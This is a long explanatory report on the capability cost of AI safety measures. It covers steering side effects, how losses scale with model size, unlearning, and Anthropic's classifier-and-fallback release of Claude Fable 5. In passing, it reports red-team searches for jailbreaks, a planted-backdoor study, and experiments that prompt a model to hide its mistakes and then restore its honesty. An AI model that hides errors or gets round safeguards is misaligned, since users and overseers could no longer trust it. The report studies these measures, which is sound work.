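A budget protects only the abilities it covers. Raj tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on 64 math problems from GSM8K, a benchmark that had played no part in the selection. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points. With so few problems, only 14 of the 56 drops were clearly distinguishable from chance, but the average is large enough to be worrying. Knowledge questions and sentence completion are evidently poor measures of whether a model can still work through a calculation, so the budget should also cover mathematics.

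The effect of steering can also fail to carry over to ordinary use. Raj had chosen the strengths using two-option questions, then asked the models to write full answers and had another model score them from 0 to 4. Sycophancy went up and down as intended, but steering towards refusal produced an average refusal score of 2.51, slightly below the 2.62 without steering. A few answers from one model never ended. A developer who ran only the two-option test would have seen a safety gain that might not appear in ordinary use.

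*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) compared 23 ways of changing a model's behaviour, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. It measured how clearly the answers expressed a target concept and combined 11 side effects into one score, covering fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias and resistance to jailbreaks, among others. Side effects generally grew as steering became more effective. No activation steering method expressed the concept more clearly than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects.

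On the smaller model, for example, the prompt raised the concept score by 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered the answers' relevance to the user's request by 0.11. Simple steering with an average-difference vector raised the concept score by only 0.31 and lowered relevance by 0.27. On prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the relevance loss from steering grew to 0.61, so a strength that looks safe in English may not be safe in other languages. But the targets were mostly topics and styles, and the two methods could rank differently for refusal or honesty. A prompt is also little help if an attacker can override it.

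Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved unrelated scores. Reversing the vector removed or reversed those gains, which suggests that they came from overlap between concepts rather than random disturbance. The same overlap could improve a capability at one strength and reduce it at another, so a sweep should include weak settings as well as strong ones.

### Forecasting side effects

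Testing every ability at every strength takes a lot of work, so it would help to know in advance which ones are at risk. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours affected a list of 67, such as conciseness, refusal and depth of explanation. It tested three models, with about 128,000 answers from each. Steering had a real effect in between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and measured behaviours. The typical effect was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, but each steered behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average.

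The angle between two steering vectors is a poor predictor of such effects, though researchers often use it. It explains at most 23% of the variation. One reason is that the angle is the same whichever vector is used to steer, while the effects often differ. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made answers more open about uncertainty, but steering towards openness about uncertainty made them less thorough.

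Ong and colleagues' own forecast uses only ordinary, unsteered answers. They trained a probe $r_j$ to recognise each behaviour $j$ from the activations at a later layer, and a matrix $W$ to predict those activations from the ones at the layer where steering takes place. The predicted effect of steering with vector $v_i$ on behaviour $j$ is

$$\hat M_{ij} = (Wv_i)\cdot r_j.$$

A positive number means more of the behaviour and a negative number means less. For the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

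The forecast is useful for deciding what to test first, but it can't replace the tests. It predicts the direction of an effect better than the size. A language model assigned all the scores, and blind human ratings reproduced its ordering for only 4 of 15 prominent behaviours. The list covers the style and conduct of answers, so the method has not been shown to forecast a drop in MMLU or GSM8K scores.

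### Why one study found almost no loss

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) reports much more reassuring results. The paper is mainly about jailbreaks, but it also tests six models on MMLU and TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, with three steering vectors at strengths of −1.5 and 1.5. It describes performance as virtually unchanged.

Their detailed results are less reassuring. Llama 2 7B scored 59.6% on MMLU without steering and lost between 3.6 and 8.5 points in each of the six steered runs. This fits Raj's findings, which covered the same model and similar strengths. No other model lost more than 3.2 points, but the test could hardly have detected a loss in some of them. Gemma 7B scored 22.0% in every run, below the 25% expected from guessing. Each of the four Qwen models had the same TriviaQA score, to one decimal place, with and without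 steering. Steering would probably have changed at least one of these scores, so it may not have taken effect in that test.

Qwen2.5-7B gained up to 12.3 points on MMLU when steered. Its unsteered score was 46.1%, but Sun and colleagues measured 73.5%. The scoring program was probably rejecting many correct answers, and some steering vectors may have changed the answers' format so that it accepted more of them.

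Li and colleagues tested two mild steering strengths and compared average results, whereas a developer would increase the strength until the model reached a target level of safety. O'Brien and colleagues set the strength of a refusal feature high enough to stop most harmful answers, and they found large capability losses. Mild steering can cause little capability loss, but a developer needs to know the loss at the strength that makes the model safe enough.

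### Steering only when the activations call for it

Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token, whether or not anything is wrong. Conditional steering acts only when the input or the model's activations suggest a problem, which should leave ordinary work alone. Herbster and colleagues tested two versions of it. For each token, they measured how far the activations lay along the honesty direction, a number $\rho$, and compared it with the classifier's boundary $m$. Tokens above the boundary stayed as they were. For tokens below it, the two methods differ:

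- **Steering to a target** moves every such token to the same point $T$, well inside the honest side, by adding $T-\rho$ along the direction.
- **Mirror steering** adds $2a(m-\rho)$, where $a$ sets the strength. The further a token is below the boundary, the larger the push.

Suppose the boundary is 0, the target is 10 and $a$ is 4. A clearly dishonest token at −2 moves 12 units with the target method and 16 with the mirror method. A nearly neutral token at −0.1 moves 10.1 units with the target method but only 0.8 with the mirror method.

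The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt that told it to hide its mistakes and measured how much honesty each method restored. They then repeated the experiment with a prompt that made the model cold and dismissive, and this time they steered it towards compassion. The behaviour scores in the table run from 0 to 100, and the MMLU scores are percentages.

| Method | Honesty | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU with compassion steering |
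|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt, no steering | 24 | 82.2 | 25 | 82.2 |
| Uniform steering | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| Steering to a target | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| Mirror steering | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

The unsteered MMLU score is for the model without a harmful prompt. Mirror steering lost about 3 points on MMLU at worst, while steering to a target lost about 16 under honesty steering, even more than uniform steering. This happened because the model's activations for ordinary text, including MMLU questions, lie near or below the honesty boundary. The target method therefore pushed harmless tokens far, while the mirror method barely moved those close to the boundary. On Qwen3.6-27B, the target method preserved capability under honesty steering too.

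Mirror steering restored less honesty than uniform steering in this experiment. The gap almost disappeared on MASK, a separate test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. The model was honest 53.6% of the time without steering, 75.5% with mirror steering and 77.1% with uniform steering. Mirror steering looks like the better choice for most uses, unless the developer needs the most honesty possible.

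The researchers chose the strengths that maximised the behaviour score while keeping the text at least 90% as coherent as the normal model's. This rule did not include MMLU. The target method met the coherence requirement, scoring 87 out of 100 against the normal model's 95, but it lost 16 points on MMLU, which suggests that fluent text is weak evidence that a model has kept its knowledge.

Conditional steering barely slows the model, which took about 61 milliseconds to generate a token with or without it. Setting the boundary is harder. The researchers derived it from honest and dishonest answers, without any neutral text. A developer can check the boundary by running ordinary prompts through the model and measuring the share of tokens the method would steer. If that share is high, the method works almost like unconditional steering.

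### Steering during training

Steering can also stop a model from picking up a bad trait during fine-tuning, a method that *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) calls preventative steering. The developer adds the vector for the *unwanted* trait while the model trains. Suppose fitting some flawed training data would normally shift the activations by 3 units towards making things up. If steering already supplies those 3 units, training puts much less pressure on the weights to produce the shift. The developer removes the vector after training, and the finished model runs without steering.

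Chen and colleagues found that steering a finished model at inference could lower its accuracy on MMLU, while preventative steering, which is applied during training, preserved it better. Preventative steering helps because it leaves the activations unchanged once the model is in use. A developer who tested only for the unwanted trait would miss this difference in accuracy.

Preventative steering suits a developer who is about to fine-tune a model and knows which trait the data might encourage. It can't correct a model that is already finished, and the developer loses the main convenience of steering, which is being able to change the strength at any time. The developer still has to compare several strengths, but each one requires a separate training run.

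## How the loss varies with model size

Small models cost far less to train and test than large ones, so developers would like to try a safety intervention on a small model and use the result to predict the capability loss in the model they plan to release. In most experiments so far, larger models have lost less capability. But there are exceptions, and hardly any of the experiments varied only the model's size.

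### The 2022 results

The best-known finding comes from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The paper applied RLHF to seven models with between 13 million and 52 billion weights, rewarding answers that people judged helpful and harmless. It compared each model before and after RLHF on seven tests: MMLU, HellaSwag, TriviaQA, the easy and hard sets of ARC science questions, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage).

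The smaller models did worse on average after RLHF, and Bai and colleagues called their alignment taxes "severe". The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion weights, did better when the questions came without worked examples (zero-shot) and about as well as before when the prompt included a few (few-shot). TriviaQA was the only test on which they did not improve. The switch from loss to gain came at roughly 10 billion weights, but Bai and colleagues tested no model between 2.7 and 13 billion, so they could not locate it precisely.

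The large models' gain probably came from learning to answer questions more than from any change in their knowledge. A pretrained model may not treat a bare question as something to answer, and either RLHF or a few worked examples can correct that. This would explain why the gain disappeared in the few-shot tests. The gain could also have hidden a real loss from the harmlessness training.

Bai and colleagues suggest that large models lose less because they are less prone to catastrophic forgetting. Their training method also suited large models better. Almost all the human comparisons involved answers from 52-billion-weight models, so the reward model was scoring small models' answers that looked unlike its training data. Training was also less stable for the small models, and the researchers cut some runs short. But InstructGPT was larger than any of these models and still lost reading comprehension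 and translation ability.

A few months earlier, Askell and colleagues had tested the same range of sizes with a much milder intervention, a prompt of 14 example conversations. On programming tests, which used versions of the models fine-tuned on Python code, the small models got worse and the two largest improved, as with RLHF. On LAMBADA, the prompt caused a small loss that did not depend on model size. A developer who had run only one of these tests would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

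These models also differed in how much training they had for their size. Each was trained on 400 billion tokens, which is about 31,000 tokens per weight for the smallest and 8 for the largest. This difference may have affected how easily later changes damaged them.

### Young's theory

Young offers a reason why some losses should shrink as models grow while others stay. The theory treats safety and each skill as directions in the space of a model's activations, as steering does. The number of activations at a layer is the model's width, $d$. Young defines three quantities:

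- The **safety direction** $v$ has length 1, and moving the activations along it makes the model safer.
- The **capability direction** $c_i$ also has length 1 and is the direction in which skill $i$ improves fastest.
- The **tax rate** for skill $i$ is $\tau_i = (v\cdot c_i)^2$. It is 0 if the two directions are perpendicular and 1 if they lie along the same line.

If the capability directions are perpendicular to one another, the total tax rate $\tau$ is the sum of the separate rates. A change of length $B$ can then improve safety by up to $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$ without affecting any of the skills, to first order. At a total rate of 0.19, for example, the developer can get 90% of the maximum safety improvement this way.

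A model represents many more concepts than it has activations, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. Young splits the overlap between safety and a skill into two parts:

$$v\cdot c_i = \gamma_i + \epsilon_i.$$

The intrinsic overlap $\gamma_i$ comes from the data and would remain however wide the model became. The packing residual $\epsilon_i$ is the extra overlap that comes from squeezing many concepts into a limited space. Squaring the sum gives

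$$\tau_i = \gamma_i^2 + 2\gamma_i\epsilon_i + \epsilon_i^2.$$

If the packing is random, $\epsilon_i$ is as likely to be positive as negative, so the middle term averages zero. The last term averages $1/d$, because the squares of the $d$ components of a vector of length 1 add up to 1 and a random vector favours none of them. With $m'$ skills that have no intrinsic overlap with safety, the total is approximately

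$$\tau \approx \tau_0 + \frac{m'}{d},\qquad \tau_0=\sum_i\gamma_i^2.$$

Suppose one skill has an intrinsic overlap of 0.3 with safety and 40 others have none. The fixed part is 0.3² = 0.09. At a width of 1,000, the packing part is 40/1,000 = 0.04, so the total is 0.13. The total falls to 0.10 at a width of 4,000 and to 0.0925 at 16,000, but more width cannot take it below 0.09.

In practice, the packing part shrinks slowly as models grow, because width grows much more slowly than the number of weights. Askell and colleagues kept the number of layers in proportion to the width, so the number of weights grew roughly with the cube of the width. Their largest model had 4,000 times as many weights as their smallest but was only 16 times as wide. In such a series, a model with ten times the weights is a little over twice as wide, which cuts the packing part of the tax rate by just over half. The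 expected loss of skill shrinks even more slowly, because it depends on the overlap itself, while the tax rate is the overlap squared. For a push of fixed length along the safety direction, ten times the weights would reduce the typical loss from packing by only about a third.

Young proposes measuring the tax rate of each task in models of increasing width. If the rate keeps falling, the overlap is incidental and larger models will reduce it. If it levels off, the task and safety are intrinsically linked. Young's candidates for such a link include persuasive writing, which relies on the same understanding of a reader as manipulation does, and advanced chemistry, where the same knowledge can help someone make a dangerous compound. In the theory, increasing the width also never helps if the number of incidental skills grows as fast as the width, because $m'/d$ then stays constant.

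Young has not tested these predictions, which assume that safety and skills correspond to straight directions, that the intervention is small enough not to change those directions, and that the packing is random. Real models, however, learn structured representations. The theory also describes only average behaviour and does not cover deliberate attacks.

Squaring the overlap also discards its sign. A push towards safety improves a skill if the safety and capability directions point the same way and harms it if they point in opposite ways, but the tax rate is the same in both cases. The rate therefore measures how closely safety and a skill are linked, but it cannot explain why RLHF harmed Anthropic's small models and helped the large ones.

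### Steering small and large models

Steering experiments allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can apply the same procedure to several finished models. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Goodfire's Auto Steer, a tool that takes a description of a behaviour and selects which sparse-autoencoder features to adjust. They steered two Llama models towards 14 behaviours, such as being funny, formal or misleading, while the models reasoned through 171 MMLU questions. A language model then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

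| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU without steering (%) | 64.1 | 85.5 |
| MMLU with steering (%) | 46.3 | 73.4 |
| Capability loss (points) | 17.8 | 12.1 |
| Increase in the behaviour score | 0.56 | 0.48 |

The larger model lost about a third less capability, but steering also changed its behaviour less. Per unit of behaviour change, the small model lost 32 points and the large one 25, so the larger model may have lost less partly because the intervention was weaker. Sprejer and colleagues tested only the tool's default strength and say that this could explain the difference between the models. The average also includes some very large losses. For example, steering the 70-billion-weight model to be motivational cut its accuracy to 36.3%.

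The same steering coefficient can push two models by very different relative amounts, because the typical length of the activations varies by orders of magnitude between models. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* by setting the relative strength, which is the size of the push as a share of that typical length, estimated from 10,000 web documents for each model. They steered models towards or away from moral values such as care and fairness, and tested 11 of the steered models on 2,000 MMLU questions.

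No model lost more than 2.25 percentage points on MMLU at relative strengths up to 0.2. The table shows the change in MMLU score, in percentage points, at a relative strength of 0.4 in each direction. A dash means the researchers did not run the test.

| Model | Pretrained, −0.4 | Pretrained, +0.4 | Instruction-tuned, −0.4 | Instruction-tuned, +0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −4.65 | −4.35 | −0.90 | +0.30 |
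| Qwen2.5 7B | −5.20 | −1.30 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −1.25 | −0.80 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | – | – | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.65 | −0.15 | −2.85 | −0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | – | −0.15 | +0.40 |

The instruction-tuned Llama models and the pretrained Qwen models fit the idea that larger models lose less. The instruction-tuned Qwen models show no such trend, since none changed by more than a quarter of a point. Differences between models of similar size are larger than most differences between sizes. At −0.4, the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B differed by more than 5 points. Instruction tuning seemed to reduce the loss in Qwen and Mistral, but the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B lost more than the pretrained one.

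The choice of steering vector also affected the loss more than model size did. At a relative strength of −0.2, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.6 points with a vector built from average differences and 3.4 points with one built from sparse-autoencoder features.

Pushes of equal relative strength are comparable, but their effects can still differ. Yu and colleagues found that the same relative push shifted the moral answers of pretrained Qwen models two to four times as much as those of the tuned versions. The tuned models may have kept their MMLU scores partly because steering affected them less. The losses in this study were also much smaller than with Auto Steer, perhaps because Yu and colleagues steered only the last token of each question and took the most likely option as the answer, so the steered model did not have to write out any reasoning.

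### Fine-tuning small and large models

*Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) applied one safety fine-tuning method to four models with 2 to 8 billion weights. The method gradually switches off the neurons most involved in refusing while it trains the model to prefer safe answers, so that other parts of the network learn to refuse as well. It then switches the neurons back on. The training data included 1,000 general and harmless examples to protect ordinary abilities. The table gives the change in each score in percentage points. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to.

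| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −1.77 | 0.00 | −2.25 | −1.50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −3.15 | +0.60 | −2.02 | +1.03 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.69 | −0.09 | −1.18 | −0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.37 | −3.67 | +2.32 | +3.00 |

The MMLU results show no consistent trend with model size. On HellaSwag, the results improve steadily from the smallest model to the largest, while on ARC-Challenge the largest model lost the most. The apparent effect of size therefore depends on the benchmark. The four models also differ in more than size. They come from three companies that used different training data and recipes, and the method did not make them all equally safe. Even the two Llama models belong to different releases.

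The DirectRefusal experiments allow a closer comparison because they used the same safety data on two reasoning models from the s1.1 series. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-weight model lost 71 points, while the 32-billion-weight model lost 43 in one team's experiment. In another team's experiment, the larger model's final score was 26 points higher than in the first team's. Details of the training or testing can therefore affect the score about as much as a fourfold difference in size.

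### How high and low scores mislead

A large model can appear to lose less capability than a small one simply because the test is easy for it. Suppose steering reduces the lead of every correct answer over the next-best option by the same amount in both models. If that eliminates the lead for 20% of the small model's correct answers but only 5% of the large model's, the small model loses four times as large a share of them. On a harder test, more of the large model's leads would be narrow, so its loss would be larger.

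Losses are also hard to detect when a model scores very low before the intervention. Yu and colleagues measured an unsteered score of 26.45% for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, barely above guessing, so its small changes under steering don't show whether it is robust. If a test is too hard for the small models and too easy for the large ones, the measured losses could follow almost any trend with model size.

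The same loss in points can also equal a larger share of training compute at a higher score. Suppose that, in one family of models, ten times the training compute raises the MMLU score from 60% to 70%. If the score rises evenly with the logarithm of compute, a 2-point loss is equivalent to dividing the compute by $10^{2/10}$, or about 1.6, so the safer model performs like one trained with 63% of the compute. If, for larger models, ten times the compute raises the score only from 80% to 84%, the same loss is equivalent to dividing the compute by $10^{2/4}$, or about 3.2, so the safer model performs like one trained with about a third of the compute.

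### A size sweep that could settle the question

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, found no earlier work that directly measured how the effort or cost of reaching a fixed level of safety changes with size. Most of the related studies compared two to five sizes or mixed different families. Canale's paper sets out a protocol for measuring it, with choices that researchers should preregister, meaning publish before they see any results. Applied to capability loss, it would work roughly as follows:

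1. Choose a family with at least five sizes, the largest at least 100 times the smallest, all pretrained on the same data with the same recipe. The Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion weights, meet this condition. Qwen2.5 extends from 0.5 to 72 billion, but its sizes differ in architecture and training settings.
2. Fix a safety target, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers together with a maximum rate of over-refusal. Without the second limit, a model could pass by refusing everything.
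3. Apply one safety recipe to every size in gradually increasing amounts, and measure the capability loss at the point where each model reaches the target. Record any model that never reaches it, since leaving it out would bias the trend.
4. Leave out models too weak to do the task at all. Convert each loss into the training compute it is worth, and keep the sign so that gains count as gains.
5. Report the change between each pair of neighbouring sizes as well as the overall trend, because a single fitted line can hide a turning point.

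The existing comparisons omit step 3. The same amount of training or steering can leave one model much safer than another, and the less safe model may keep more of its ability for that reason alone.

Canale also calculates how precise the measurements have to be. If the cost is positive at every size, one can fit a power law

$$\text{cost} = aN^{\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $\alpha$ sets how fast the cost changes. A negative $\alpha$ means that larger models lose less. With five sizes spread evenly over a hundredfold range, estimating $\alpha$ to within 0.1 either way requires the cost at each size to stay within about 11% of the fitted line. For a loss of 2 points, that is 0.22 points. The full MMLU test set has a standard error of about 0.19 points when safety training changes 5% of the answers, so the question sampling alone would use up most of the allowance. Differences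 between repeated training runs would come on top.

Nobody has yet run the full protocol. Canale ran a reduced, preregistered pilot on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion weights, but its main results concern the compute needed to correct a behaviour and do not settle how much capability is lost. For false answers, the compute needed hardly changed with model size ($\alpha = -0.05$). For risky stated dispositions, $\alpha$ was 0.48, so a model ten times as large needed about three times the compute. The results for sycophancy and for a planted backdoor were too uncertain to classify.

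In both clear cases, the compute rose faster between the largest models than the overall trend implied. A forecast from the small models would therefore have underestimated how much compute the large ones needed, and capability loss could behave the same way. Small models are still useful for rejecting methods that do obvious damage and for finding out which skills to watch. For a release decision, the developer has to measure the loss on the model it intends to release.

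## Restricting one dangerous field: Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5

A developer may want to restrict a model in one dangerous field, such as breaking into computer systems or designing pathogens, without affecting its other abilities. The developer can keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model, weaken the skill during training, or put a classifier in front of the unchanged model. All three also affect ordinary work, because people who fix software need much of what attackers know, and vaccine researchers need much of what weapon makers need.

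### Removing knowledge by filtering or unlearning

Data filtering removes documents about the dangerous field from the pretraining data, so the model never learns from them. In the 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text on dual-use biology, which could serve either medicine or weapons. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous material, and the researchers found no loss on unrelated benchmarks. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation required. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on text about biological threats. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so filtering protects less once a model can search the web.

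Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model that already has it. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a model so that hazardous text produced scrambled activations while ordinary text produced nearly the same activations as before. On Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion weights, accuracy on four-option questions about hazardous biology fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above guessing. Accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions fell from 44.0% to 28.2%. The MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

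Most of the collateral loss does not show up in that average. The model did far worse on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, which are ordinary exam material. Those two subjects make up fewer than 300 of about 14,000 questions, so getting them all wrong would lower a model's overall score by less than 2 points.

Both methods take the knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers with a good reason to ask. Filtering makes the most sense for a model whose weights anyone can download, since whoever runs such a model can leave the classifier out. A company that runs its own model can give different people different levels of access.

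### Weakening one skill in training

Anthropic took an intermediate approach with Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, by reducing the model's cyber abilities during training. This means the finished model needs fewer safeguards. But finding vulnerabilities is closely related to finding ordinary bugs, so the training may also make the model worse at debugging, and the reduction applies to all users, including those with legitimate purposes.

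The collateral loss from this step is hard to isolate without a second Opus 4.7 trained the same way except for the reduction. Neighbouring releases differ in too many other ways to serve as a comparison. For example, Anthropic measured 69.3% for Opus 4.7 and 96.7% for its successor, Opus 4.8, on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad under similar settings, and cybersecurity training can hardly explain a gap that large.

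Opus 4.7 also kept some attacking skill after the reduction. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got a later model, Claude Fable 5, to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tried could produce the same demonstration, including Opus 4.7 and the much smaller Haiku 4.5. The task was evidently easy, so this result doesn't show how well Opus 4.7 would do on a difficult attack.

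### One model with two levels of access

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners who defend important software. Claude Fable 5 has the same weights and went to everyone, but with extra classifiers. The classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as distillation, which is the large-scale collection of a model's answers to train a competitor. Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests instead of Fable 5.

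Anthropic explained in the launch announcement that models of this class are very good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that a security engineer and a criminal can ask the same question. In biology, the company had until then blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons, and it was no longer confident that this was enough.

In one experiment, Anthropic asked six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three teams had plant-disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. If the model can make up for missing expertise in protecting crops, it may do the same for someone trying to destroy them. However, six teams is a tiny sample. Anthropic still judged the model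 to be short of its threshold for helping to create new weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

Anthropic also chose to launch quickly with classifiers that were too broad and narrow them later. At launch, most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus 4.8. The company deliberately blocks requests that are probably harmless, a practice it calls a safety margin. Requests that barely trigger the classifier are therefore still some way from being dangerous, so someone who narrowly evades it gains little of use. Fable 5 had a larger margin than any earlier Claude model.

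A wide margin flags mostly ordinary work because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 security questions is malicious, and the classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Out of a million questions, it would catch 990 malicious ones and flag 49,950 harmless ones, about 50 for every real catch, so it would inconvenience many more defenders than attackers.

In return, the safeguards stopped most attempts to get round them. With fallback switched off, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

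What happens to a flagged request depends on how the customer reaches the model:

- **In Anthropic's own apps**, Opus 4.8 answers automatically and a notice tells the user.
- **Through the API**, the connection that other companies' software uses, the request fails by default and the software receives a reason. The customer can turn on automatic fallback, or write code to send the request elsewhere.

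So the same classifier can leave one customer with a slightly weaker answer and another with none. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus is a far better experience than a refusal. That is surely right, but API customers get a refusal unless they change the default.

### What fallback cost on Anthropic's tests

Mythos 5 is an almost ideal reference model for measuring how much capability Fable 5 loses to its extra safeguards. In Anthropic's main results table, only four benchmarks have scores for both models on the same set of tasks, and all four test programming or computer use. The table below gives these scores in percent and the loss in percentage points.

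| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Capability loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5 | 95.0 | 88.6 | 0.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder repairs to real software) | 80.3 | 80.0 | 69.2 | 0.3 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 | 0.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on a command line) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 | 3.7 |

A half-point difference on SWE-bench Verified is two or three of its 500 problems and could well be chance, so the safeguards barely reduce performance on ordinary software repair.

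Terminal-Bench is different. It has 89 tasks, and Anthropic ran each one five times. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, or about 93 of 445, a classifier stepped in and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. If the other trials averaged 88%, the same as Mythos 5 overall, the average $x$ for the fallback trials follows from

$$0.791\times 88 + 0.209\,x = 84.3,$$

which gives about 70%.

That figure depends on the flagged tasks being about as hard as the rest. If Mythos 5 would have scored only 80% on them, its average on the others must have been about 90%, and the estimate for the fallback trials is 62%. If the flagged tasks were easier than average, the estimate rises above 70%. For each point that the true value is above the assumed 88%, the estimate falls by nearly 4 points, and for each point below, it rises by the same amount.

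The *cost* of a fallback does not depend on that assumption. Let $f$ be the share of trials with a fallback, $M$ the score Mythos 5 would get on those trials, and $F$ the score after fallback. On all the other trials the two versions are the same model, so

$$\text{capability loss} = f\,(M-F).$$

With a loss of 3.7 points and $f$ at 0.209, $M-F$ is about 18 points, regardless of how hard the flagged tasks were. Chance matters more, because if random variation between runs changed the overall gap by 1.5 points, this estimate would change by about 7 points.

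The 18-point loss on flagged tasks is surprisingly large, since Mythos 5 beats Opus 4.8 by only 5.3 points on the whole benchmark. If the loss on those tasks had also been 5.3 points, Fable 5 would have scored about 86.9%. One likely reason for the larger loss is that the flagged tasks resemble security work, where Mythos 5 has its largest lead. Another is that Opus 4.8 has to continue work that another model planned and half finished. The published scores can't distinguish between these explanations, but running Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 separately on the flagged tasks from the start would.

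A later model provides a rough outside check. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), from the independent testing company Vals AI, reports 267 runs of Terminal-Bench 2.1, of which 23 involved a fallback. The score was 85.02% with the fallback runs' actual results and 79.03% with all 23 counted as failures. These scores correspond to 227 and 211 successes, so 16 of the 23 fallback runs succeeded (70%), compared with 211 of the other 244 (86%). This closely matches the estimate for Fable 5, but the closeness may be partly chance, because the standard error with only 23 runs is about 10 points, and this was a different model with a newer fallback. The result still supports the view that fallback runs do noticeably worse than the rest.

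For science, where the classifiers intervene most, Anthropic's results table gives scores only for Mythos 5. Comparing these with Opus 4.8's scores suggests what Fable 5 would lose if every question fell back to Opus 4.8 and the handover itself didn't lower the scores. The loss would be 9.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam without tools (a very hard test across many subjects), 9.1 points on the professional version of HealthBench, and 6.1 points on the hard part of BioMysteryBench, a biology test. Anthropic left Fable 5 out of ProgramBench, in which a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form, because the cyber classifiers block that kind of task. Rebuilding a program can also be legitimate work, for example when a company has lost the source code of an old system.

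### Four ways to score a blocked question

Outside testers could not get Mythos 5, so they had to decide how to handle Fable 5's refusals, and their choice could greatly change the result. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test. The score was 93.18%, the second-best of any model, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. It fell to 55.56%, ranking 94th, when refusals counted as failures.

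The difference between the two scores also shows roughly how many questions the classifiers blocked. Correct answers from Opus 4.8 account for 37.6 points, so at least 37.6% of the questions fell back to it. Fable 5 itself answered 55.6% correctly, so at most 44.4% fell back. Fable 5 therefore got between 89% and 100% of the questions it answered right. The table explains each number.

| Scoring rule | What it measures | GPQA Diamond |
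|---|---|---|
| Full model without the extra safeguards (Mythos 5) | The ability of the weights | 94.1%, in Anthropic's own test |
| Fallback answers included | What a customer gets with fallback on | 93.18% |
| Only questions Fable 5 answered itself | The model's ability where the safeguards don't intervene | 89–100% |
| Refusals counted as failures | What a customer gets with fallback off | 55.56% |

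The safeguards lowered the score on this test by about 1 point with fallback and by nearly 39 points without it. The 1-point drop comes from comparing two testers' results and amounts to two answers out of 198, so the real drop could be zero.

A small loss with fallback on GPQA Diamond is also less reassuring than it looks, because the benchmark is saturated, which is why Anthropic plans to stop reporting it. On research problems that only the stronger model can solve, falling back to the weaker model means failing to get the answer. A developer should measure the capability loss from fallback on tasks where the two models clearly differ.

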